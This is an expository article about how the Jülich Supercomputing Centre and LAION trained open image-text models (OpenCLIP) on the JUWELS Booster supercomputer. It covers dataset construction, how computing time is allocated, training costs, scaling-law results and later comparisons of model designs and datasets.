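# The Jülich Supercomputing Centre and LAION: training open foundation models on public computers

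## Who are the partners, and how did LAION's work get onto a public supercomputer?

The Jülich Supercomputing Centre (JSC) is a public research facility in western Germany that runs large computers for science. LAION, short for Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is a German non-profit that publishes datasets and AI models for anyone to use. Since 2021, researchers who belong to both have worked on open foundation models. Developers train a foundation model once on very broad data, and then they or others use or adapt it for many tasks. The main product of the collaboration is OpenCLIP, which includes open-source code and a family of models that match images with captions. LAION's members trained many of these models on JUWELS Booster, a publicly funded supercomputer at JSC.

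Companies had built the earlier large models of this kind and kept the training data private. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) argued in *LAION-5B* that research had therefore "pooled into a small number of industrial research labs". Repeating the work openly required a dataset of hundreds of millions of captioned images and a very large computer to train a model on it. LAION's volunteers could build the dataset themselves, but they needed someone with access to such a computer.

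### JSC and JUWELS Booster

JSC is part of Forschungszentrum Jülich, an interdisciplinary research centre near Cologne that belongs to the Helmholtz Association, Germany's network of large public research centres. In a presentation, Jülich Supercomputing Centre (2021) listed its work as running supercomputers, training people to use them, supporting scientists' applications and doing its own research.

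JUWELS has two parts, according to Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *JUWELS* page. The Cluster, which dates from 2018, relies mainly on ordinary processors. The Booster, added in 2020, relies on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. It has 936 nodes, which are separate computers with four NVIDIA A100 GPUs each, for a total of 3,744 GPUs. A fast network joins the nodes so that hundreds of GPUs can train one model together. At the launch, Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Supercomputer Made in Jülich Setting New Benchmarks* (2020) described JUWELS as the fastest computer in Europe and the seventh fastest in the world. JUWELS was not intended only for AI. It also runs simulations, including models of the Earth system, so AI training reduces the computing time available to other sciences.

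### A volunteer community with members inside JSC

LAION started in response to DALL-E, a model that generates images from written descriptions. OpenAI announced it in January 2021 without releasing the code, training data or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). LAION's founders told Falling Walls, a Berlin organisation that awards science prizes, that this spurred them to start training an open replica and to collect data for it with volunteers' help. The community met on the chat platform Discord, where it had more than 25,000 members by 2023. Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher in Hamburg, was one of its main organisers. Others joined from Paris, Bucharest and Cologne, and later from Seattle and Montreal.

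Published lists of the founders differ. LAION's *Team* page lists Schuhmann, Jenia Jitsev, Richard Vencu, Romain Beaumont and Robert Kaczmarczyk as founders, and Theo Coombes, Mehdi Cherti and Aarush Katta as founding members. Falling Walls' *LAION* profile includes Jan Ebert among the founding members and omits Coombes and Katta. LAION's own list seems the better guide to who holds which title, though both lists include the two people most important to the link with Jülich.

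Jitsev trained in computer science, psychology and neuroscience, joined Forschungszentrum Jülich in 2013 to work on neuroscience and medicine, and moved to JSC in 2017, according to Helmholtz's *Jenia Jitsev* profile. He heads JSC's Scalable Learning and Multi-Purpose AI Lab and is a founder and the scientific lead of LAION. He was already listing both affiliations in November 2021, on *LAION-400M* (2021), the paper on LAION's first large dataset. Cherti works in the same JSC lab and, according to Helmholtz, is also a co-founder of LAION.

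Two more members of Jitsev's lab, Marianna Nezhurina and Gijs Wijngaard, now belong to LAION's team, and lab members co-authored the open audio and video datasets in LAION's *News & releases*. In 2023 LAION won the Falling Walls award for a breakthrough in science and innovation management. Falling Walls credited JSC as a collaborator, along with the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI and the University of Washington.

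### What CLIP does

CLIP is the other model that OpenAI announced in January 2021. LAION set out to reproduce it and also used it to collect the data.

The model contains two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns text into an embedding of the same length. In training, the model receives a batch of N images with their captions and computes a similarity score for each of the N × N possible image-caption pairs. Training adjusts both networks so that the N true pairs score high and the others score low. The images come from the web with their captions, so nobody has to label them by hand.

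The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The model can use this score to sort images into categories it was never explicitly trained on. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, followed OpenAI's procedure. For each category *j*, they averaged the text embeddings of a set of short descriptions from earlier papers and scaled the result to length one, which gives a vector *c<sub>j</sub>*. The model then assigns an image with embedding *φ(x)* to the category for which the product *φ(x)* · *c<sub>j</sub>* is largest. Its zero-shot accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly this way, without training on that test's own examples. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, CLIP raised the best zero-shot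 accuracy from 11.5% to 76.2%.

OpenAI published CLIP models but did not release the 400 million image-text pairs it had trained them on. According to Schuhmann, the largest open collections at the time held around 10 million.

### How LAION built its datasets

LAION's first answer was LAION-400M, released in August 2021. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, described the method in detail:

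1. The raw material came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web. Volunteers' programs read its metadata files and picked out image links with alt text, the short description that a web page can give in place of an image.
2. The programs downloaded the images and dropped those smaller than 5 kilobytes, those with fewer than five characters of text, and duplicates.
3. A small CLIP model from OpenAI, ViT-B/32, scored how well each text fitted its image. The programs threw away every pair with a similarity below 0.3, a threshold the team had chosen after people judged samples at different values.
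4. Further checks with CLIP tagged sexual content and removed images that looked as if they might be illegal.

About 413 million pairs remained. The work took a few months and little equipment. At its peak, the system added 25 million pairs a day with 100 single-core download workers and one consumer graphics card. Schuhmann thanked Reddit's "data hoarders" for running workers, and friends and relatives "that did not know what they were helping with".

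LAION-5B followed in March 2022, built with the same method but fourteen times as large. Schuhmann and colleagues started with more than 50 billion candidates and removed about 90%, using a threshold of 0.28 for English and 0.26 for everything else. Of the 5.85 billion pairs left, 2.32 billion were in English (LAION-2B) and 2.26 billion were in more than 100 other languages. The software could not determine the language of the remaining 1.27 billion, whose text was often the name of a product or place.

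Both datasets are lists of links and captions, so anyone training on them must download the images again. LAION says on its *Questions, answered* page that it discarded the pictures after scoring them. The 2021 post mentions a 10-terabyte version of LAION-400M with small copies of the images, "for internal use". Outside researchers later found links to illegal material that the filters had missed.

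It is somewhat awkward that a company's model, CLIP, selected the data for an open dataset. Schuhmann and colleagues admitted that CLIP's flaws and biases carry over into the data, and that a filter as small as ViT-B/32 probably let weak matches through and lost some good ones. In *Artificial Intelligence for All!*, a 2023 Helmholtz interview, Jitsev said later tests had shown that the approach also works without the filter. Performance then drops, though Jitsev thought more data might make up for it.

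### How researchers get time on JUWELS

Training was the part volunteers could not do at home. In the same interview, Cherti said pre-training takes 300,000 GPU-hours or more, even at comparatively small scale. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so a single GPU would need over 34 years.

Three bodies stand between a researcher and that much computing. The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing (GCS), which brings together the national centres in Stuttgart, Garching and Jülich, finances JUWELS. Its money comes from federal and state ministries, as JSC set out in *JUWELS* (2019). The John von Neumann Institute for Computing (NIC) allocates the Gauss Centre's share of time on the Jülich machine. JSC operates it. An application goes roughly like this:

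1. **The call.** GCS invites large-scale proposals twice a year. In early 2022, to take one round from Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Calls for Computing Time Applications* (2022), researchers had from 17 January to 14 February to apply.
2. **The applicant.** A principal investigator at a German university or publicly funded research institute submits the proposal. Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *Apply for computing time* page also lists separate routes for Forschungszentrum Jülich's own staff and for the Helmholtz AI community.
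3. **The request.** The proposal states how much computing the project needs on each part of the machine, in processor core-hours or in total arithmetic operations.
4. **The decision.** Reviewers assess the proposals. The GCS Peer Review Board decides which ones gain the status of large-scale project, for which they must need at least 2% of a system's yearly capacity.

For JUWELS, that 2% came to 45 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a year, according to Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *New GCS Large-Scale Projects Started in May 2022* (2022). The supplement to *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2023) gives the peak speed of one A100 as 19.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, so the threshold is about 640,000 GPU-hours. Two training efforts of 300,000 GPU-hours each would fall just below it. Few projects got that much: the May 2022 round admitted five large-scale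 projects on JUWELS, and the November round eight, as reported in HPCwire's *GCS Highlights Large-Scale Projects Started in November 2022* (2022).

Jitsev and Cherti mattered so much because the second step was open to scientists at JSC, but not to a schoolteacher in Hamburg or a programmer in Seattle. Cherti described using the lab's expertise "to get the LAION community experts onto the supercomputers at Jülich". Some of the people who then ran the training did not work at JSC. In *LAION-5B*, the post that announced the dataset, Beaumont (2022) credited Cade Gordon, of the University of California, Berkeley, with training the first small model on JUWELS Booster, with help from the developer Ross Wightman. The same post credits Jitsev with "compute resource acquisition".

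Jitsev was therefore probably the applicant, but no public document confirms it. The papers and posts acknowledge GCS and NIC without giving a project name, a principal investigator or the amount of time granted, and the announcements of the 2022 rounds contain only totals. No formal agreement between JSC and LAION appears to be public either. Beaumont wrote simply that LAION was "currently working together" with Jitsev's lab and the OpenCLIP developers. From the available evidence, the arrangement seems to consist of shared people and competitive grants, so outsiders can check its results but not how much public computing time it used under each proposal.

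### What the public side supplied, and what companies supplied

Only some of the models in *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP* (Beaumont, 2022) were trained on JUWELS Booster. In the models' names, the letter indicates size, rising from B through L and H to g, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches into which the model cuts an image. Wightman ran the experiments up to and including L/14 on JUWELS Booster. Beaumont trained the two larger models, H/14 and g/14, on a cluster belonging to Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, using around 800 A100 GPUs at a time. Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing models and datasets, mostly helped in other ways.

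| Supplier | Computing | Storage and hosting | People and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSC, with GCS and NIC | JUWELS Booster time for models up to L/14 | Space on JUST, JSC's storage system | System administrators; Jitsev and Cherti as researchers |
| Stability AI | GPUs for H/14 and g/14; some of the computing that produced LAION-5B | Storage and hosting space | Financial support for LAION |
| Hugging Face | Some of the computing that produced LAION-5B | Public hosting of datasets and models | Financial support for LAION |

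JSC's staff gave substantial support, and Cherti and colleagues singled out one administrator, Damian Alvarez, for "endurance and patience" during long sessions on the Booster. In this kind of training all the GPUs work in step, and Beaumont found on Stability's cluster that a single faulty GPU could hold up the rest. A grant from the federal research ministry also paid part of Jitsev's and Cherti's costs.

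H/14, which Beaumont called the best open-source CLIP model as of September 2022, was trained on Stability's cluster, so it doesn't count as an achievement of the public computer. The strongest model in that release trained on JUWELS Booster was L/14, the same size as the largest CLIP model OpenAI had published.

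## What did training OpenCLIP on LAION data cost, and what did it show?

L/14 was one of 29 models in the collaboration's founding study, which Cherti and colleagues posted in 2022 and published at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, in 2023. They wanted to measure how much a CLIP model improves when it is larger or trains on more data or for longer. Earlier studies of this kind had mostly covered models that handle only text or only images, or had used private data that outsiders could not use to repeat the work.

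The team varied three things:

- **Model size.** There were five sizes (B/32, B/16, L/14, H/14 and g/14), ranging from about 150 million weights to 1.37 billion.
- **Dataset size.** The models trained on 80 million pairs, on LAION-400M or on LAION-2B.
- **Samples seen.** Each run processed about 3, 13 or 34 billion image-text pairs, counting repeats. The longest runs went through LAION-2B about 15 times and through the 80-million subset about 425 times.

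The team trained every combination for the three smaller models, 27 runs in all. H/14 and g/14 needed too much compute for that, so the team trained each once on LAION-2B, with 34 billion samples for H/14 and 13 billion for g/14.

### The contrastive loss and the case for large batches

The contrastive loss turns CLIP's image-caption similarity scores into one number for training to reduce. For image *i* in a batch of *N* pairs, it is

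*ℓ<sub>i</sub>* = −log [ exp(*s<sub>ii</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s<sub>ij</sub>*) ]

where *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the cosine similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, multiplied by a scale that the model learns. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption. The loss is therefore close to zero when the model is confident and right, and log *N* when it guesses at random. The same formula applies to each caption against all the images, and training reduces the average of the two.

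A larger batch makes the task harder, because each image comes with more wrong captions. Cherti and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for large batches. The mutual information between images and texts, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, is at least log *N* minus the loss, where *N* is the batch size. A larger batch raises the most that this bound can guarantee, but that doesn't prove the model learns more. In practice, going from batches of roughly the size OpenAI had used (32,768) to 64,000 or more raised ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) later reported that a batch size of about 32,000 is already close to optimal.

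The stronger reason for the large batch was to keep close to a thousand GPUs busy. Each one needed enough images, and this alone pushed the batch to between 86,000 and 88,000 images.

### Running it on a thousand GPUs

Each GPU held a full copy of the model and processed its own share of the batch, and the GPUs then combined their corrections to the weights. The contrastive loss complicates this because it compares each image with captions on all the other GPUs. For a batch of 32,768, the full table of similarity scores has over a billion entries and takes 4 GB on every GPU.

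Cade Gordon wrote the code that avoids this. Each GPU collects the embeddings of the whole batch but scores only its own images against all captions and its own captions against all images. This shrinks the tables to 64 MB at 256 pairs per GPU without changing the weight updates.

The team measured how L/14 training speed scaled up from a single four-GPU node. Training reached 95% of the speed expected from perfect scaling on 256 GPUs, 91% on 512 and 84% on 1,024. The paper gives 1,520 as the highest number of GPUs used, although none of the 29 runs in its cost table used more than 1,024.

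A worse problem appeared about halfway through training L/14, H/14 and g/14, when the loss suddenly rose. Beaumont wrote that it levelled off at around 11. Random guessing in a batch of 79,000 gives a loss of log *N*, or 11.3, so the models had fallen back to roughly chance level. Lower learning rates, limits on the size of each correction and changes to the architecture did not help.

Switching the number format from float16 to bfloat16 worked. Both use 16 bits, but float16 cannot represent values above about 65,500, while bfloat16 covers a much wider range with less precision. Cherti and colleagues suspected that large models produce internal values too big for float16. Consistent with this, Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues later found that even coarser 8-bit formats worked if the training setup discouraged large internal values.

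The paper's main text says bfloat16 solved the problem, but that was the fix on Stability AI's cluster. At Jülich, according to Hugging Face's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-L/14*, Ross Wightman restarted the L/14 run from before the crash in 32-bit precision, which was about 10% slower. Bfloat16 may not have been necessary. The EVA-CLIP team, whose model is similar in size to g/14, reported in Weights & Biases' *ViT-g-14* that float16 stayed stable when the software adjusted the scale of the loss during training. However, their model started from pretrained networks, which may have made it easier to keep stable.

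### What the runs cost, and who supplied the computing

The 29 runs took 1,058,318 GPU-hours. JUWELS Booster can supply 89,856 GPU-hours a day, so the total is about 12 days of the whole machine's capacity. The L/14 run on LAION-2B used 384 GPUs, about a tenth of the Booster, for 319 hours.

Cherti and colleagues put the energy use at 370 MWh. This seems to be an estimate from an assumed power draw, because their figures work out to about 350 watts per GPU in every run. If so, it may leave out processors, networking and cooling. The reported GPU-hours are a minimum for the project. For example, the control experiments trained B/32 on LAION-400M several times with the same number of samples, but the cost table lists that combination only once.

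LAION's announcement says H/14 and g/14 were trained on Stability AI's cluster, so the whole total should not be credited to Jülich. However, a copy of the OpenCLIP documentation says both were trained on JUWELS Booster.

The model cards, which LAION publishes alongside the weights, support the announcement. Hugging Face's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-H/14* and *Model Card for CLIP ViT-g/14* both name the Stability cluster, and the g/14 card thanks only Stability for computing. The documentation uses nearly the same sentence for L/14, H/14 and g/14 and refers readers to these cards for details, so the error probably came from copying.

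| Largest run on LAION-2B | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours | MWh | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32, 34 billion samples | 824 | 51 | 42,307 | 14.8 | Stability AI (probably) |
| B/16, 34 billion samples | 344 | 121 | 41,726 | 14.6 | JUWELS Booster |
| L/14, 34 billion samples | 384 | 319 | 122,509 | 42.9 | JUWELS Booster |
| H/14, 34 billion samples | 824 | 279 | 229,665 | 80.4 | Stability AI |
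| g/14, 13 billion samples | 800 | 137 | 109,392 | 38.3 | Stability AI |

Hugging Face's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-B/16* says Mehdi Cherti trained the model on JUWELS Booster. The OpenCLIP documentation names Stability for B/32, which was trained with the same number of GPUs and the same batch size as H/14.

Without the three Stability runs, about 677,000 GPU-hours remain, equivalent to 7.5 days on the whole Booster. The public machine contributed at most this much to the listed runs, since the cost table doesn't list where each one took place. The total is slightly more than the 640,000 GPU-hours a year that qualified a project as large-scale on JUWELS in 2022.

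Training soon became much cheaper. The title of a 2023 paper listed on Hugging Face's CLIPA-v2 page reports 81.1% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for under $10,000. H/14 reached 78.0% and would have cost about $230,000 at an assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour. CLIPA-v2 was trained on a different dataset, so the saving didn't come from the training method alone.

### How the models compared with OpenAI's CLIP

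Cherti and colleagues tested the models on ImageNet, on VTAB+ (a set of 35 classification tests) and on retrieval with COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The retrieval score is the share of captions for which the model ranks the right image in its top five.

| Model | Training data | Samples seen | ImageNet | VTAB+ | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI L/14 | Private, 400 million pairs | 13 billion | 75.5% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
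| OpenCLIP L/14 | LAION-400M | 13 billion | 73.1% | 51.5% | 68.4% |
| OpenCLIP L/14 | LAION-2B | 34 billion | 75.2% | 54.6% | 71.1% |
| OpenCLIP H/14 | LAION-2B | 34 billion | 78.0% | 56.4% | 73.4% |

The paper first compares OpenAI's L/14 with the L/14 trained on LAION-2B. The two are almost level on ImageNet, and the open model is ten points ahead on retrieval, but it saw more than two and a half times as many samples. With the same number of samples and a dataset of about the same size, the open model was 2.4 points behind on ImageNet and still 7 points ahead on retrieval. So the open project matched OpenAI's ImageNet result, but it needed considerably more computing to do so.

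The averages also combine very different results on individual tests. The L/14 trained on LAION-2B scored 93% on recognising car models, against 78% for OpenAI's L/14. It scored 54% on handwritten digits, against 76% for OpenAI's, and even the much smaller B/32 trained on LAION-2B scored better than 54%.

Test images that leaked into the training data probably don't explain the results. About 1% of ImageNet's test images were also in LAION-400M. The overlap was highest, at 5%, for a set of sketches, and removing the duplicates from that set changed H/14's score by only 0.02 points. The team said its duplicate check was simple and may have missed some.

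### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from the resources used to train it. Cherti and colleagues used

*E* = *βC<sup>α</sup>*

Here *E* is the error rate and *C* is the total computation, which is the number of operations per image-text pair multiplied by the number of samples seen. Because *α* is negative, error falls as computation grows, and it falls faster when *α* is more negative. To find the constants *α* and *β*, the team sorted the models into bins by total computation, took the best model in each bin and fitted a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes.

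For OpenCLIP on ImageNet, *β* is 5.86 and *α* is −0.11. H/14 needs 191 billion multiply-and-add operations per pair and processed 34 billion pairs in training. The paper counts computation in billions of operations, so *C* is about 6.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>. The formula then gives an error of 22.8%, compared with the measured 22.0%. Rounding *α* to two decimal places could easily account for the gap.

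Multiplying the computation by ten multiplies the error by 10<sup>*α*</sup>:

| Test | *α*, OpenCLIP | *α*, OpenAI's CLIP | Error cut from 10× computing, OpenCLIP | Error cut from 10× computing, OpenAI's CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.11 | −0.16 | 22% | 31% |
| Five harder variants of ImageNet | −0.13 | −0.24 | 26% | 42% |
| COCO retrieval | −0.08 | −0.05 | 17% | 11% |
| Flickr30K retrieval | −0.19 | −0.10 | 35% | 21% |

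These cuts are relative, so an ImageNet error of 25% would fall to about 19.4% on OpenCLIP's curve and 17.3% on OpenAI's. Halving the error would take roughly 545 times the computing for OpenCLIP and 76 times for OpenAI's CLIP, if the curves held that far. On retrieval, OpenCLIP improves faster than OpenAI's CLIP.

The law describes models whose size, data and training length grow together. Keeping one of these fixed can limit the gains from increasing the others. After training on 13 billion samples, B/32 scored slightly lower with LAION-2B than with LAION-400M (62.5% against 63.2%), but after 34 billion it scored clearly higher (66.5% against 64.1%). From the shorter runs alone, one might have concluded that the extra data was useless.

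### Do the training data explain the difference?

Cherti and colleagues suggested that OpenAI's way of collecting its data had brought it closer to ImageNet's categories, while LAION's CLIP-based filter might have favoured image-text pairs that suit retrieval.

Their control experiments rule out some alternative explanations. The architectures were the same, and the main known difference in training was the batch size, which changed accuracy by at most half a point. Two identical B/32 runs differed by nearly as much by chance, 0.4 points. Training on a random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B gave nearly the same result as training on LAION-400M, so the two datasets can be treated as smaller and larger versions of the same dataset.

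Cherti and colleagues also fitted curves to OpenAI's ResNets, which are CLIP models trained on the same private data but with an older type of image network. The ResNets also improved faster than OpenCLIP on ImageNet and more slowly on retrieval, and the team took this as further support. In their supplement, though, the ResNets have an *α* of −0.13 on ImageNet, which is closer to OpenCLIP's −0.11 than to the −0.16 of OpenAI's other models. The architecture therefore seems to affect the slope as well. The retrieval evidence is clearer, because both of OpenAI's model families have an *α* of −0.05 on COCO.

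A more basic weakness is that OpenAI's main curve rests on three models, all trained for the same number of samples. Nobody outside the company could add a fourth because the data are private. OpenCLIP's curve comes from runs that varied the data and training length as well as the model. The paper gives no margins of error for the slopes, and the team admitted that it had few data points and could not fully tune the larger models.

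Training methods also affect accuracy. *Scaling Language-Image Pre-training via Masking* (2022) reports 74.6% on ImageNet for an L-size model trained on LAION-400M with parts of each image hidden. That is 1.8 points higher than OpenCLIP's score with the same data, and closes about two-thirds of the gap to OpenAI's L/14 model.

Training the same model on both datasets would be the decisive experiment, but OpenAI has kept its dataset secret. Cherti and colleagues instead proposed changing how an open dataset is filtered and measuring the effect on different tasks, though they didn't do this in their study. Later experiments that changed only the filter found large differences in ImageNet accuracy. The data therefore probably explain much of the difference, especially on retrieval, but the study doesn't establish how much.

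### Did the predictions hold?

The team used its scaling law to predict the accuracy of models it had not yet trained. It expected g/14 to reach 79.1% on ImageNet after training on 34 billion samples from LAION-2B, and G/14, a larger model with 2.5 billion weights, to reach 80.5%. LAION later released both models.

Jenia Jitsev did the longer g/14 training run partly on JUWELS Booster and partly on Stability's cluster, using 1,480 GPUs. The model scored 78.4%, according to its model card, reproduced in PaddleNLP's *CLIP-ViT-g-14-laion2B-s34B-b88K*. The scaling law had predicted a gain of 1.1 points over H/14, but the actual gain was 0.4, so assuming no gain would have been more accurate. At the speed Beaumont measured for g/14 on Stability's cluster, the run would have taken about 309,000 GPU-hours, which the study's total does not include.

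G/14 came nearer to its target. *REACHING 80% ZERO-SHOT ACCURACY WITH OPENCLIP* (Wortsman, 2023) reports 80.1% zero-shot accuracy, but only after averaging the weights of three versions of the model. The best single version reached 79.45%, a full point below the prediction. On COCO retrieval, the averaged model scored 74.9%, against a predicted 75.7%.

This was not a clean test of the law, which assumed the standard training method. To reduce computation, Wortsman dropped half of each image's patches for most of the training, used batches of 160,000 and then fine-tuned on complete images. The standard method would have used more computation for the same number of samples. Stability supplied the GPUs, so the model doesn't count towards Jülich's results.

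Both models fell short of their predictions. Returns may already have been shrinking faster than the fitted line allowed, or the largest models may have been poorly tuned, since the forecast for g/14 explicitly assumed a "well-tuned" model. Two models are too few to tell which. The law's predictions just beyond the range of the data were accurate to about one point, which is good enough for rough planning but not for deciding whether the step from H/14 to g/14 was worth 300,000 GPU-hours.

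## Can open scaling studies show which model design or dataset is better?

A published model's accuracy depends on its design, its training data and the amount of computing used to train it, and developers usually change all three at once. SigLIP, for example, is a variant of CLIP whose loss is calculated separately for each image-caption pair. An L-size SigLIP model scores 80.4% on ImageNet, while OpenCLIP's L/14 scores 75.2%. But SigLIP's training also used a private dataset, 40 billion samples instead of 34 billion, and slightly larger images, so readers can't determine from the two scores alone whether the new loss helped.

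Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) proposed a way around this in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*. They train each candidate at many scales on the same open data, fit a curve of error against computation for each, and compare the curves. Four of the study's seven authors work at JSC, and six list LAION as an affiliation.

### The designs, datasets and scales

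The main comparison is between CLIP and MaMMUT, a 2023 design that also learns to write captions. MaMMUT's text network processes each caption twice. In the first pass, it reads the whole caption and produces an embedding for the usual contrastive loss. In the second, it predicts each word from the image and the preceding words. Training reduces the sum of the contrastive and captioning losses. The second pass adds about 20% to the computation per image-caption pair at size L/14, so the team compared the designs at equal computation rather than equal samples seen.

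They used three open datasets of 1.4 billion pairs each:

- **Re-LAION-1.4B** comes from LAION's 2024 safety revision of LAION-2B. About 30% of the links were dead by the time the team downloaded it.
- **DataComp-1.4B** also comes from Common Crawl, but its makers filtered it differently.
- **DFN-1.4B** is the output of a neural network trained to pick good pairs. It had also lost about 30% of its links.

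The team used 15 model sizes, up to about a billion weights for CLIP, and 11 training lengths, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion samples. Runs on the DFN dataset stopped at the L/14 model size and 300 million samples. They also tuned the learning rate and batch size for each run, because a poorly tuned candidate would look worse than it is.

For each design, they took the lowest error at each level of computation and fitted

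*L*(*C*) = *A*(*C* + *B*)<sup>−*α*</sup> + *E*

The first OpenCLIP study used a plain power law. The formula here adds *B*, which flattens the curve at very small amounts of compute, where models are close to guessing, and *E*, a floor that the curve can't go below however much compute is used.

All this took 2.27 million GPU-hours, about twice as many as the first study. The team used JUWELS Booster, the smaller JURECA machine and the JEDI prototype at Jülich, and LEONARDO in Italy. They also tried keeping the learning rate constant to reduce compute. Normally the rate falls during a run, so every training length needs its own run. With a constant rate, one run per model size covers all the lengths. Nezhurina and colleagues put the saving at 98%, but their totals for DataComp are 372,000 GPU-hours with a constant rate and 1.03 million with a falling one, a saving of 64%.

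### Where the curves cross

CLIP is better at small scales and MaMMUT at large ones. The fitted constants for DataComp give these ImageNet accuracies:

| Computation (GFLOPs, or billions of operations) | CLIP | MaMMUT |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 58% | 55% |
| 10<sup>11</sup> | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 78% | 80% |

MaMMUT overtakes CLIP at roughly the compute needed to train CLIP L/14 on 600 million image-text pairs, so tests limited to smaller runs would have favored CLIP. The curves cross at a similar point on all three datasets, for both ImageNet and COCO retrieval, and also with a constant learning rate. When the team fine-tuned the models to outline objects in images, MaMMUT took the lead with much less compute, at about 10<sup>9</sup> GFLOPs.

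SigLIP did no better than CLIP, and possibly slightly worse, when both were trained on DataComp. Its lead in published scores therefore probably comes from the data and the other differences, not the loss. MaMMUT also beat a captioning-only design and CoCa, an older design that combines the same two losses. The team had fewer measurements for these other designs and couldn't tell whether CoCa would overtake CLIP at larger scales.

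### How well the curves predicted larger runs

To test the curves, Nezhurina and colleagues fitted them only to runs below 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> GFLOPs and predicted the ImageNet accuracy of four larger ones, each with about 3 billion samples:

| Held-out run | Predicted | 95% interval | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | 75.9% | 75.1–76.6% | 76.6% |
| CLIP H/14 | 77.9% | 77.0–78.9% | 78.4% |
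| MaMMUT L/14 | 77.7% | 77.1–78.3% | 78.4% |
| MaMMUT H/14 | 80.1% | 79.3–80.9% | 79.4% |

Every prediction was within 0.7 points, though one result fell just outside its interval. With a lower cut-off of 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>, four of six results fell outside their intervals. The intervals include uncertainty in the fitted constants but not random variation between runs, so they are probably too narrow. Without the floor *E*, the formula predicted 82.4% for MaMMUT H/14, which was three points too high.

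The harder test was openMaMMUT-L/14, the model the team released. Jenia Jitsev trained it on 12.8 billion samples from DataComp, using 1,024 A100 GPUs and 35,300 GPU-hours. The paper doesn't identify the machine. The model reached 80.3% on ImageNet, below the curve's prediction of 82.0% and outside its interval of 81.5% to 82.6%.

Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the shortfall to repetition, since MaMMUT went through the dataset about nine times and the prediction assumed mostly fresh data. That may be right, but it doesn't fit well with the result for CLIP, because repetition would have to hurt MaMMUT much more than CLIP. The DataComp team had trained a CLIP L/14 on the same data for the same number of samples, and it scored 79.2%, close to the predicted 79.6%.

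The estimated gap between two designs also depends on which curves are fitted. At openMaMMUT's budget, the curves of error against computation put MaMMUT two points ahead of CLIP, while those of error against samples seen put it only 0.4 points ahead. The measured lead was 1.1 points, but MaMMUT used about a fifth more computation. MaMMUT seems to be the better design at this scale, though the size of its advantage is uncertain.

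The curves are little help far beyond the measured range. In the object-outlining test, the fitted floor is an error of 49.8% for MaMMUT and 46.8% for CLIP. With a constant learning rate, the ImageNet floors are 19.8% for MaMMUT and 12.1% for CLIP. Taken literally, both fits would put CLIP back in front at around 10<sup>13</sup> GFLOPs, about four times the computation of the study's largest run. No measurement supports this prediction, and the floor is hard to estimate from runs whose error is still well above it.

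### Which dataset is better depends on the test

With both designs, DataComp gave better ImageNet results than Re-LAION, while Re-LAION was level or slightly ahead on retrieval. This supports Cherti and colleagues' suggestion that filtering explains much of the difference between OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP. DataComp roughly matched OpenAI's private data on ImageNet and, like Re-LAION, outperformed it on retrieval.

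The dataset also seems to have mattered more than the model design. CLIP L/14 scored four points higher when trained on 12.8 billion samples from DataComp than on 34 billion from LAION-2B, and switching to MaMMUT added only about one more point.

DFN beat the other two datasets on ImageNet and on COCO retrieval, and Nezhurina and colleagues recommend it. But its makers fine-tuned their filtering network on ImageNet and COCO data, so the network may favour pairs that suit those two tests. DFN's lead would be more convincing on tests that weren't used to build the filter. The DFN runs also stopped at about 10<sup>11</sup> GFLOPs.

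A later dataset shows how far the ranking can shift between tests. Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026), in *LAION-BVD*, collected 80 million web videos with a total length of 13.5 million hours. This was a wider collaboration, in which JSC and LAION worked with the University of Tübingen and other partners. The team extracted 300 million frames, had a small AI model caption them, and trained CLIP models on the results. These are the scores for B/32 after 300 million samples:

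| Training data | ImageNet | COCO, finding an image from its caption |
|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION | 44% | 46% |
| DataComp | 50% | 45% |
| LAION-BVD frames | 24% | 56% |

Most of the ImageNet gap seems to come from the captions rather than the pictures. At 128 million samples, training on DataComp gave a score of 40%, and training on the video frames gave 19%. When the team replaced DataComp's captions with ones from its own captioning process, the DataComp score fell to 23%. A comparison of two datasets can therefore reflect how their captions were written more than which pictures they contain.

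### Audio models and the move to JUPITER

LAION presents its newest release as doing for audio what LAION-5B and OpenCLIP did for images. *LAION-Audio-XL* (Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues, 2026) describes the release's two parts, a dataset of 365 million captioned clips and a family of five models called CLAP2. CLAP models match sounds with descriptions, as CLIP matches images with captions. Five of the paper's seven authors belong to LAION, three of them also to JSC, and the other two work at universities in Munich and Tübingen.

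The team started with 1.48 billion clips, about 80% of them from YouTube videos with Creative Commons licences. They removed duplicates, silence and clips that overlapped with the test data, then thinned out common types of sound while protecting rare ones. Finally, they dropped clips longer than 30 seconds. AI models wrote most of the captions.

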